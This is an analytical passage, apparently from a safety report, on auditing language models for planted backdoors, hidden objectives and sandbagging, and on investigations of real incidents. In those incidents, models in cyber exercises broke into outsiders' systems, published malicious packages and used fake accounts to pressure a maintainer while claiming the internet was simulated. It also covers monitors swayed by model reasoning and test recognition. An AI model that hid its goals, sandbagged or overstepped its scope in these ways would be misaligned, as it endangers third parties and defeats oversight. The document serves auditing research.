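In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a small add-on that makes a model report its own learned behaviors. They trained it on hundreds of other models whose behaviors they knew, and it scored 59% on AuditBench. The next-best tool in their comparison scored 53%, but text completion had scored 58.0% in the original AuditBench study, so the add-on's advantage may be small.

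All these figures are generous in that the agent gets ten guesses. At least nine of them may be wrong, and auditors of a real model would have to check every one.

### One goal behind 52 biases

In an earlier game, four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) describes a public version based on Llama 3.3 70B.

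The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. For example, according to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. They then had the model write several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many biases it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring answers. They held out five biases by removing every example that their classifier flagged as relevant to any of them.

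The model also became much more likely to exploit the held-out biases, which it had read about in the documents but never practiced. This suggests that it had learned something like a goal of pleasing reward models. But another version, trained instead to imitate the high-scoring answers, exploited the practiced biases more than before and the held-out ones less.

The goal may also be narrower than it sounds. In another test, the model's prompt included a news article about a new bias. The model followed the bias only slightly more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to someone else, and the difference was within the margin of error.

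The researchers next trained the model to conceal its objective. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective or supplied the first words of the answer, but the model kept exploiting the biases as much as before. Auditors who treated confessions as the symptom and trained them away would have hidden the behavior without removing it.

One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model recommended films for no reason, added pointless decimals, quoted a country's population or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviors share a mechanism. In the original Llama model, however, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and the researchers don't report disabling it to see whether the behaviors stop.

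Suppose auditors found 47 of the 52 biases and trained each one out of the model. The other five could remain, because the model can exploit a bias without having practiced it. They might also disappear, since removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others. The replication didn't try to remove any biases, but the model is public, so researchers could train away some of them and measure the rest. If the rest were still strong, the training would have removed individual biases but not their underlying cause.

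Auditors probably wouldn't find 47 biases. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to this model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, including one of the held-out ones, compared with two without the add-on. The answers never mentioned that the model was trying to please reward models. The researchers had trained the add-on to report one behavior per model, which may partly explain why the answers left out so many biases.

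### Games that include benign models

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so an agent that always reports one never raises a false alarm. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the research organization FAR.AI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), which describes a game where some models had no hidden behavior. The game was about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. The red team trained two models to do badly unless a password appeared in the prompt, and prepared three benign models as decoys. One password was a string of meaningless tokens, and the other was an unusual indentation.

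The blue team could compare each model with a small Llama model that it knew was benign. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
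|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the small Llama model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before fine-tuning, it named Cedar as the only model fit for release. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded confident answers, but it still suspected the wrong models.

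Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate the small Llama model, so its mistakes looked natural. The benign models also had odd habits that seemed deliberate. One automated reader flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on a science test as suspicious. Yew was the small Llama model itself with extra layers that did nothing, and the auditors distrusted it partly because they expected a more capable model.

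Changing the prompts was no more reliable. The team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and some benign models improved more than Cedar did. Probes, simple classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception, correctly singled out Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't rely on them.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test. This exposed Cedar and would probably have exposed Oak if the team hadn't run out of time, since Oak's score on the hacking challenges later rose by about 35 percentage points. The same training raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

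Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train away possible sandbagging without waiting to detect it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that this requires access to training and is difficult for open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate. It also argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

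This advice is harder to apply to a backdoor. A sandbagger misbehaves during the test, so the auditors have prompts that trigger the problem and can train on them. The coding model's auditors have no such prompts for Merrow Shipping. Even in this game, selective sandbagging caused trouble because training on tasks where a model wasn't sandbagging generally didn't help on the tasks where it was, as Taylor and Bloom explain in a commentary.

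The blue team had done better in an easier trial game, catching one of two sandbaggers with no false alarms. That game's sandbaggers made more obvious mistakes, and its benign models had no distracting habits. The games involved ten models and one blue team in all, so the researchers don't claim to have measured a detection rate.

### False alarms

False alarms matter more after a repair than before it, because the repaired model may well be clean. If a search always reports something, auditors can't use it to show that nothing is left. How much a clean result should change an auditor's estimate of whether the behavior remains depends on both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

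In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the two together. Their agent audited eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each, and gave every audit a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could read the fine-tuning data and compare each model with its version from before fine-tuning.

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious cases at a false alarm rate of 1%, or one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. With a threshold strict enough to rule out that false alarm, it detected 6.2%, so the higher figure depends heavily on a single audit. When the agent could only question the models, it detected 1.4% at the 1% false alarm rate.

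In a blind game that Anthropic described in January 2026, a human auditor working with an AI agent correctly separated three models trained to commit sabotage from two benign ones. The sabotage models had not been trained to conceal their behavior, so the game tested whether the audit works in easy cases.

Some false alarms occur because models report behaviors they don't have. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed a Llama model with no planted behavior to reveal its goal. The model often made one up, such as keeping users engaged. A judge counted 9% of its answers as admissions of one AuditBench behavior and 6.5% as admissions of another. The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues also tends to make clean models report behaviors from the add-on's training examples.

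Liu and Yang (2026) ran a larger test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They had GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Twenty-four contained one planted flaw each, such as treating a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra wasn't told to expect planted flaws, yet it found them in 69 of 72 audits. But of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check.

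Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Any model trained on real data has small irregularities, so before auditors declare that nothing is left, they have to say how large a remaining fault must be to matter. As in the other tests, they also need a clean reference model for comparison.

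### Searching for a second behavior

Most of these games plant one behavior in each model and end when the blue team names it. An agent that examined the coding model and reported the 2027 trigger would get full marks even if it had missed Merrow Shipping. The resulting success rate measures how often a searcher finds a behavior when it knows there is one, but not how often it finds another after the first.

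That chance may well be lower, because auditors tend to find the easy behavior first. In AuditBench, plain chat revealed the protectiveness toward animals in 94% of audits and the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 27%. If one model had both behaviors, and neither made the other easier or harder to find, the average detection rate would be about 60%, but most audits would find only the first. Auditors who applied the 60% figure to the behavior they had missed would greatly overestimate their chance of finding it.

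The reward-bias model comes closest to a test with several behaviors, and the best reported search found 16 of the 52. The sandbagging game had a second phase, but the team examined the same unrepaired models with new methods and without learning its earlier results. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave the blue team two similar models and asked which one was compromised. This test includes a clean model, but the team knows that one of the two is compromised, while auditors of a repaired model don't know whether any hidden behavior remains.

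None of these games has the blue team repair a model and then search it again. A game that did would need models with different numbers of planted behaviors, including some with only one. The blue team would find a behavior, train it away, and say whether any others remained. The red team would then have to retest every planted behavior, since training against one may have suppressed the others. Otherwise, it could blame the blue team for missing behaviors that no longer existed.

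One recent method could help with the second search, because it needs an example of the behavior but not the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on obvious examples of a bad behavior while updating only a small random share of its adjustable weights. A model that already has the behavior should need less change to show it everywhere. The method can't distinguish such a model from others if so many weights can change that every model learns the behavior, or so few that none does.

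The researchers tested this on five pairs of Qwen models. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as ignoring obvious dangers, that appeared only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review its answers. The other had learned to behave well with or without that suggestion. The researchers couldn't tell the two models in each pair apart using ten prompting techniques, with 100 answers from each model per technique. After training on 450 examples with 5% of the weights free to change, the model with the hidden habit showed it more strongly in all five pairs.

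The method also separated seven AuditBench-style models from the original Qwen model, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviors. The researchers chose those seven models because their behaviors showed clearly, and haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

The coding model's auditors could train the repaired model on flawed database code, without mentioning a year or a client, and measure how quickly it learns the flaw. Fast learning could come from a remaining Merrow Shipping trigger or from traces of the 2027 backdoor that the repair left behind. To separate the two, the auditors could plant only the 2027 trigger in a clean model, remove it with the same corrective training, and run the same test. If the coding model learned the flaw much faster than this control, they would have a reason to keep looking for another trigger.

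## Investigations of misbehavior found in real models

When a model misbehaves without anyone having trained it to, investigators have to judge for themselves whether they have found every case and every cause. They have no red team to tell them which behaviors it planted, as they would at the end of an auditing game. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after models under test attacked real people and companies.

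### Four incidents and two scans

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error in the environment, which an outside partner had built.

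Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and changed user records.
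- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down. It searched the surrounding network and broke into another organization's system.

Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model reads, writes and does during a run. The search was meant to cover every cyber evaluation in which Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried repeatedly to abandon the task, and then broke into an outsider's machine.

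Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### What finding the same four cases shows

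A scan that missed a known incident would be too weak, so finding all four counts in its favor, but four cases are a small test. If a scan catches each incident independently with probability p, it catches all four with probability p⁴. This probability is 0.66 for a scan that catches 90% of incidents, 0.32 for one that catches 75%, and 0.06 for one that catches 50%. The result makes it unlikely that the scan misses most incidents of this kind, but it could easily miss a quarter of them.

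The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain. All four came from the same partner's exercises, and Anthropic knew about them before it ran the wider scan. For the same reason, capture-recapture, which estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two searches, would be misleading here. Seeded controls would be a better test. Anthropic could write transcripts of invented incidents with different settings and kinds of harm, mix them into the pool, and count how many the scan flags.

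The first stage also limited what the scan could find, because it forwarded only about 2% of the transcripts, all with some sign of internet access. The scan would have missed a model that behaved just as recklessly inside a closed network. The filter is therefore reasonable for finding harm to outsiders but poor for finding every case of the underlying behavior.

The company that owns the coding model could make a similar mistake. If it searched only the requests that mention 2027, it would miss the flawed code that the model wrote for Merrow Shipping. It would find that code quickly if it searched for the security flaw itself in all the code the model wrote. Records of real use can therefore reveal triggers that no tester would think of, provided that auditors search for the fault rather than the known trigger.

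The second stage may also have a weakness, because it used one Claude model to judge the work of others. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The wider scan did catch this incident, but if the judging model is swayed by the reasoning it reads, it will tend to miss the cases where that reasoning is most convincing.

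Finally, a scan covers only the records it searches. While Anthropic was preparing its July disclosure, Mythos 5 was attacking real people in a test at AISI, which held the transcripts. Anthropic's claim of "no other incidents" could therefore apply only to its own records.

### The search for causes

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) accordingly reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package believing it was part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and acknowledged relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

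Two experiments led to the change. In one, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The fresh copies took 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions.

In the other, researchers edited what Mythos 5 had just read and restarted it from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. It stopped uploading the package by that route only when the text stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way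 to upload it instead.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents had two recurring causes. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

But these causes did not work the same way in every model. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Researchers replayed part of its transcript with different additions and counted how often it acted against the company's system:

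| Addition to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Training Opus 4.7 to notice when a system is real would have done little good, because it had already noticed. Investigators who had seen only one of these incidents could have correctly identified and fixed one cause but missed another that could lead to the same harm.

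Instructions also became less effective as the model took more turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A retest that places the reminder immediately before the harmful step would make it look much more reliable than it is over a long task.

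Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the models' training but found no single root cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, so reinforcement learning did not seem to be strengthening it. In some flawed computer-use tasks, the model had guessed passwords or invented data and excused this on the grounds that the website was simulated, which it was. Because many training tasks are simulations, a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

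The best evidence for a contributing cause of the biased reasoning involves training tasks that Anthropic made impossible on purpose, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now regrets that decision. In a later experiment, researchers continued training a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the checkpoint's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

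The extra training clearly helped, but it resembled the test, since both used tasks with no legitimate solution. Kutasov and colleagues' experience with look-alike scenarios is a reason to check the result in other settings. Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 scored worse on it than Mythos 5 but was much less likely to do serious harm in Anthropic's later tests.

### Repairs that lowered the rate

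For those tests, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the model's surroundings and tried to draw out misbehavior. Researchers counted a run as severe if the model took an action such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Of Mythos 5's 150 runs, 82% were severe. The rates were lower for the newer Claude Opus 5 (31%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33%).

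This is a large drop from Mythos 5, but it looks less like steady progress when compared with other models. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest, at 12%. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and the two newer models were roughly back in the range of the others. Auditors who compared a repaired model only with its worst predecessor could mistake a return to the usual rate for the removal of the behavior.

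Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. None of them included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its scope. Once the researchers built such a test, Mythos 5 failed it four times out of five. Running the old tests more often would probably not have helped, because they left out the conditions under which the behavior was common.

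Anthropic now includes the new exercises in its standard testing before release. This protects against the same failure, but the exercises will no longer be a held-out test if developers also use them to choose between training methods.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's security team discovered its incident on July 28, when general security monitoring caught data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had designed this monitoring to watch for misbehaving models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. Investigators reviewed every run and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

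Unlike Anthropic, AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI named several contributing factors, including a faulty prompt that made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. But the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so correcting the prompt would have removed one cause of the behavior but not stopped it.

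The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The count of ten runs out of 122 is accurate, but it isn't a good estimate of how often a model would start behaving this way on its own.

AISI also began searching its older tests for similar behavior. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, but did not give a result or a detection rate.

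In October, AISI (2026) introduced its follow-up in the post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 had written just before it submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue in a simulation.

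The researchers added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Auditors therefore can't use a model's correct answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do during a task.

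The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran them on eight models. For four of these models, the table compares the share of runs in which the model delivered malicious code to an outsider with its results in two of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's sandbox test measures attempts to break out of the model's closed environment.

| Model | Severe action (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Malicious code delivered (AISI) |
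|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5.1 looks almost completely repaired in two columns and far from repaired in the other. This is partly because Anthropic counted any of several severe actions, while AISI's column counts only the final stage of one kind of attack. The auditor in Anthropic's tests also tried to provoke misbehavior. Auditors who report that a behavior is gone need to specify which action they counted and how hard they tried to provoke it.

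Models can have a misbehavior rate of zero for different reasons. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever delivered malicious code in AISI's scenarios. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might deliver malicious code in an easier environment or if it were more skilled, so its zero rate is weaker evidence about its intentions than Opus 5.5's.

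### When a model recognizes the test

Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in AISI's scenarios, but they were also more likely to recognize that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models were much more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they were better at recognizing the test.

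The size of the problem depends on how often a model recognizes the test. If a is the share of runs in which it does, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Neither rate on the right can be below zero, so the rate when the model doesn't recognize the test is at most

measured rate / (1 − a)

Suppose a newer model attacks in 1% of runs. If it recognizes the test in half of all runs, it attacks in at most 2% of the others, and the improvement over Mythos 5's 60% must be largely real. If it recognizes the test in 90% of runs, the limit is 10%, which would still be a substantial improvement. But if it recognizes the test in 99% of runs, the limit is 100%, and the result doesn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize the test.

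This formula requires a good estimate of *a*, which is hard to get. A model may recognize a test without writing that it has, and asking whether it suspects a test may give it the idea. The runs in which a model suspects nothing may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, the models took severe actions only in runs where they described at least part of the situation as fake. Because they were right, their behavior is harder to judge than it was in the real incidents.

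A model's awareness that it is in a simulation can also affect comparisons between models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra did worse than its predecessors, delivering malicious code in 32% of runs in the later comparison, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its awareness of the simulation may explain some of the increase.

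Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's newer models did improve. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severe actions, even when all three had concluded that the environment was fake. This comparison controls for whether the models believed the environment was real, but the newer ones may still have been more likely to suspect that their behavior was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

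Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take misbehavior seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. The real incidents support this, because models said the same thing while attacking real systems. OpenAI has also reported that 0.76% of its internal use of models, where the work was real, showed signs that the model believed it was in a simulation.

### Outside review of the investigations

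The people who investigated these incidents had an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the models, and AISI had designed the evaluation that gave the models open internet access. The two organizations also shared findings during their investigations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be.

Anthropic's conclusions were fairly self-critical. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions at AISI. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarized the assessment's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had also withdrawn its more flattering explanation of the earlier incidents and called its training decision a mistake. These admissions are easier to trust than Anthropic's claim that its newer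 products are safer. The evidence on test recognition casts the most doubt on that claim.

METR's review could provide a more independent check. Its agreement with Anthropic was for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gave it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also arranged to share its own transcripts with METR. METR had not yet reported its findings on either set of incidents when Anthropic and AISI published their assessments.

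Outside reviewers may still depend on the companies they review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had earlier investigated an incident at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, 2026). One reader objected that OpenAI could refuse them access to future incidents if it disliked what they wrote. This is a reason to prefer access that the company can't withdraw, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

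Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of that incident. But outsiders can't check whether there was a fifth incident unless Anthropic lets them search the 481 million transcripts.

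## What software security has learned about incomplete fixes

Software companies have been repairing faults and declaring them fixed for decades. Attackers constantly test whether the faults are gone, and records of their successful attacks show how faults survive a repair.

### How many new attacks reuse old flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. In 2019, Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, began tracking and analyzing the zero-days found in real attacks. Stone reported in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that a quarter of that year's cases were closely related to flaws that were already public. In some cases, attackers had to change only a line or two of an older exploit. Stone (2022) then reviewed the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) covered the whole year.

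| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| January to mid-June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 came from flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021, so the software makers already knew attackers were interested in them.

The rise from 25% to 41% is hard to interpret. Google suggests that defenders may have become better at recognizing variants, attackers may have used more of them, or companies may have fixed flaws less thoroughly. "Closely related" is also a loose category. One of the six cases from 2020 involved font code that Apple and Microsoft had each copied from Adobe more than 20 years earlier, so when Microsoft fixed its copy, that did not fix Apple's.

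These figures also don't show how often a fix fails. Suppose companies patch 1,000 flaws in a year and leave 20 of them partly open. Attackers looking for an easy start might build 17 of their 41 zero-days from those 20. Then 2% of the patches would have failed, but they would account for 41% of the zero-days. So an auditor can't conclude from the table that a removal has a 41% chance of being incomplete. The figures do show that attackers exploit what a fix missed, which matters most for a model whose weights are public.

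More recent counts don't give the share of zero-days that were variants. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

### A patch that blocks only the demonstrated path

One of the 2020 cases involved splwow64, a Windows program that helps older applications print. Internet Explorer runs with few privileges to limit the damage a malicious web page can do, but it could send messages to splwow64, which has more privileges. Some of these messages made splwow64 copy a block of memory, and the sender chose the source, destination and size. An attacker who had taken over Internet Explorer could use this to write into splwow64's memory.

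Attackers exploited the copying step in 2019 with message type 0x75 and in 2020 with type 0x6D. In June 2020, Microsoft replaced the full memory addresses in the messages with offsets, which give a location relative to a starting point. An exploit that sent addresses would now fail, but an attacker could still choose the location by sending a suitable offset. Microsoft received a working demonstration of this in September. Its next patch, in January 2021, made splwow64 check that every copy stays inside the message's own block of memory.

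The root cause was that splwow64 let the sender decide where to write. The January patch addresses that cause, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of message types. The earlier repair resembles the training against the 2027 trigger, which changed how the coding model responds to that one trigger but left whatever writes the flawed code in place.

Other repairs in Stone's review failed in different ways:

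- The same attackers exploited four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer between 2018 and 2020. After one of Microsoft's patches, a demonstration of the flaw it was meant to fix still worked. Simply running the demonstration again would have exposed the failure.
- Google's developers fixed a flaw in how Chrome handles loops by adding a check that was sound only if the loop's step size stayed the same. An attacker could get around it by changing the step size partway through. The second patch was more cautious but introduced a new security flaw.

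A repair can also depend on another protection holding. Charrier and colleagues describe a SonicWall remote-access device that sent data objects to users' browsers and accepted them back without checking whether anyone had altered them. SonicWall's patch encrypts the objects, so an attacker can't forge one without the key. But the original flaw is still there, and the old attack would work again if another flaw leaked the key. Corrective training can similarly leave a "wrapper" around a behavior that blocks access to it without removing it.

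### The Safari flaw that came back

Even a complete fix may not last. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed properly in 2013, reintroduced in 2016, and fixed again in January 2022, after attackers had exploited it.

The flaw involved the record a browser keeps of the pages a user has visited. The browser counts the references to each piece of memory and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. One function used an entry in the history without adding to its count. If a web page's code replaced the entry at the right moment, the count fell to zero and the browser freed the memory, but the function kept using it. An attacker who controlled what filled that memory next could interfere with the browser.

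The developers in 2013 did nearly everything that security researchers ask for. They changed every function that used the entry this way, including loadInSameDocument, which the original report hadn't mentioned. They also added other protections, explained the flaw in their notes, and wrote a regression test, which automatically checks that an old fault hasn't returned.

In October 2016, as part of an update to 40 files, a developer reorganizing the code removed the reference counting from one place, apparently to tidy up. In December, an update to 95 files removed it from loadInSameDocument as well, because nothing seemed to need it any more. The flaw was then open again for five years.

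The regression test didn't detect this. It reproduced the attack from the original report, which reached the flaw by a different route that the extra protections from 2013 still blocked, so nothing happened when Stone ran it on the vulnerable version. To find a route that worked, Stone altered the browser to raise an alarm whenever it called loadInSameDocument and then ran 80 existing tests. Five triggered the alarm, and two of those showed how to reach the function.

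Safari was free of the flaw in 2013 but had it again by the end of 2016. Further fine-tuning of a language model is like reorganizing the code, and it can bring removed behavior back even when the new data look harmless. The coding model's auditors should therefore keep the prompts from every context in which they found flawed code and run them after each update. If they kept only the customer's original request for a login page, the model could keep passing that test while its database scripts for 2027 contained the flaw again.

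### Finding the cause and its variants

Stone calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of a flaw, comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere the flaw occurs, and complete if it does both. A correct repair of the coding model would stop it from writing flawed code for 2027, whatever the wording or kind of task. A comprehensive repair would also stop it from writing flawed code for Merrow Shipping.

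To get there, Stone recommends several kinds of analysis. One is root-cause analysis, which means finding the underlying flaw and how it got into the code. The coding model's auditors stopped once they had found the trigger, but they could have investigated where the model had learned to associate a year with flawed code. If they had traced this association to a batch of training files from one contributor, they could have read that contributor's other files and perhaps noticed the examples that mention Merrow Shipping.

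After finding a flaw, researchers use variant analysis to look for similar ones. They search for the same pattern in other code, examine the affected component more closely, and find out why their automated tests missed the flaw. This last step is easy to apply to models. If auditors' standard tests never triggered a hidden behavior because every prompt had a 2026 date and no client's name, varying the dates and adding client names would help the tests catch other triggers too.

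In patch analysis, someone checks a proposed patch against the flaw's root cause and looks for ways around the patch, ideally before release. Stone suggests involving the person who reported the flaw, who already knows how to exploit it. Stone also estimates that more comprehensive patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022, though that estimate was made in hindsight, when the connection between an old flaw and a new one is much easier to see.

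Software makers have also made whole classes of flaws harder to exploit, including flaws nobody has found yet. Google credits such measures with part of the fall in browser zero-days from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, though attackers were also moving to other targets. By 2025, browsers accounted for less than a tenth of zero-days, although Charrier and colleagues think attackers may also have become better at avoiding detection. The software company could do something similar by scanning all the code its model writes and rejecting any that puts a visitor's input straight into a database command. The scan would block the flawed code for Merrow Shipping even if nobody knew about that trigger. It wouldn't help with a hidden objective that affects the model's output in some other way.

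### What AI searches found in well-tested code

In 2026, AI models began to find serious flaws in programs that people had examined for decades. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic model a program's source code and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They started many copies, each on a different file, and had another copy check the reports.

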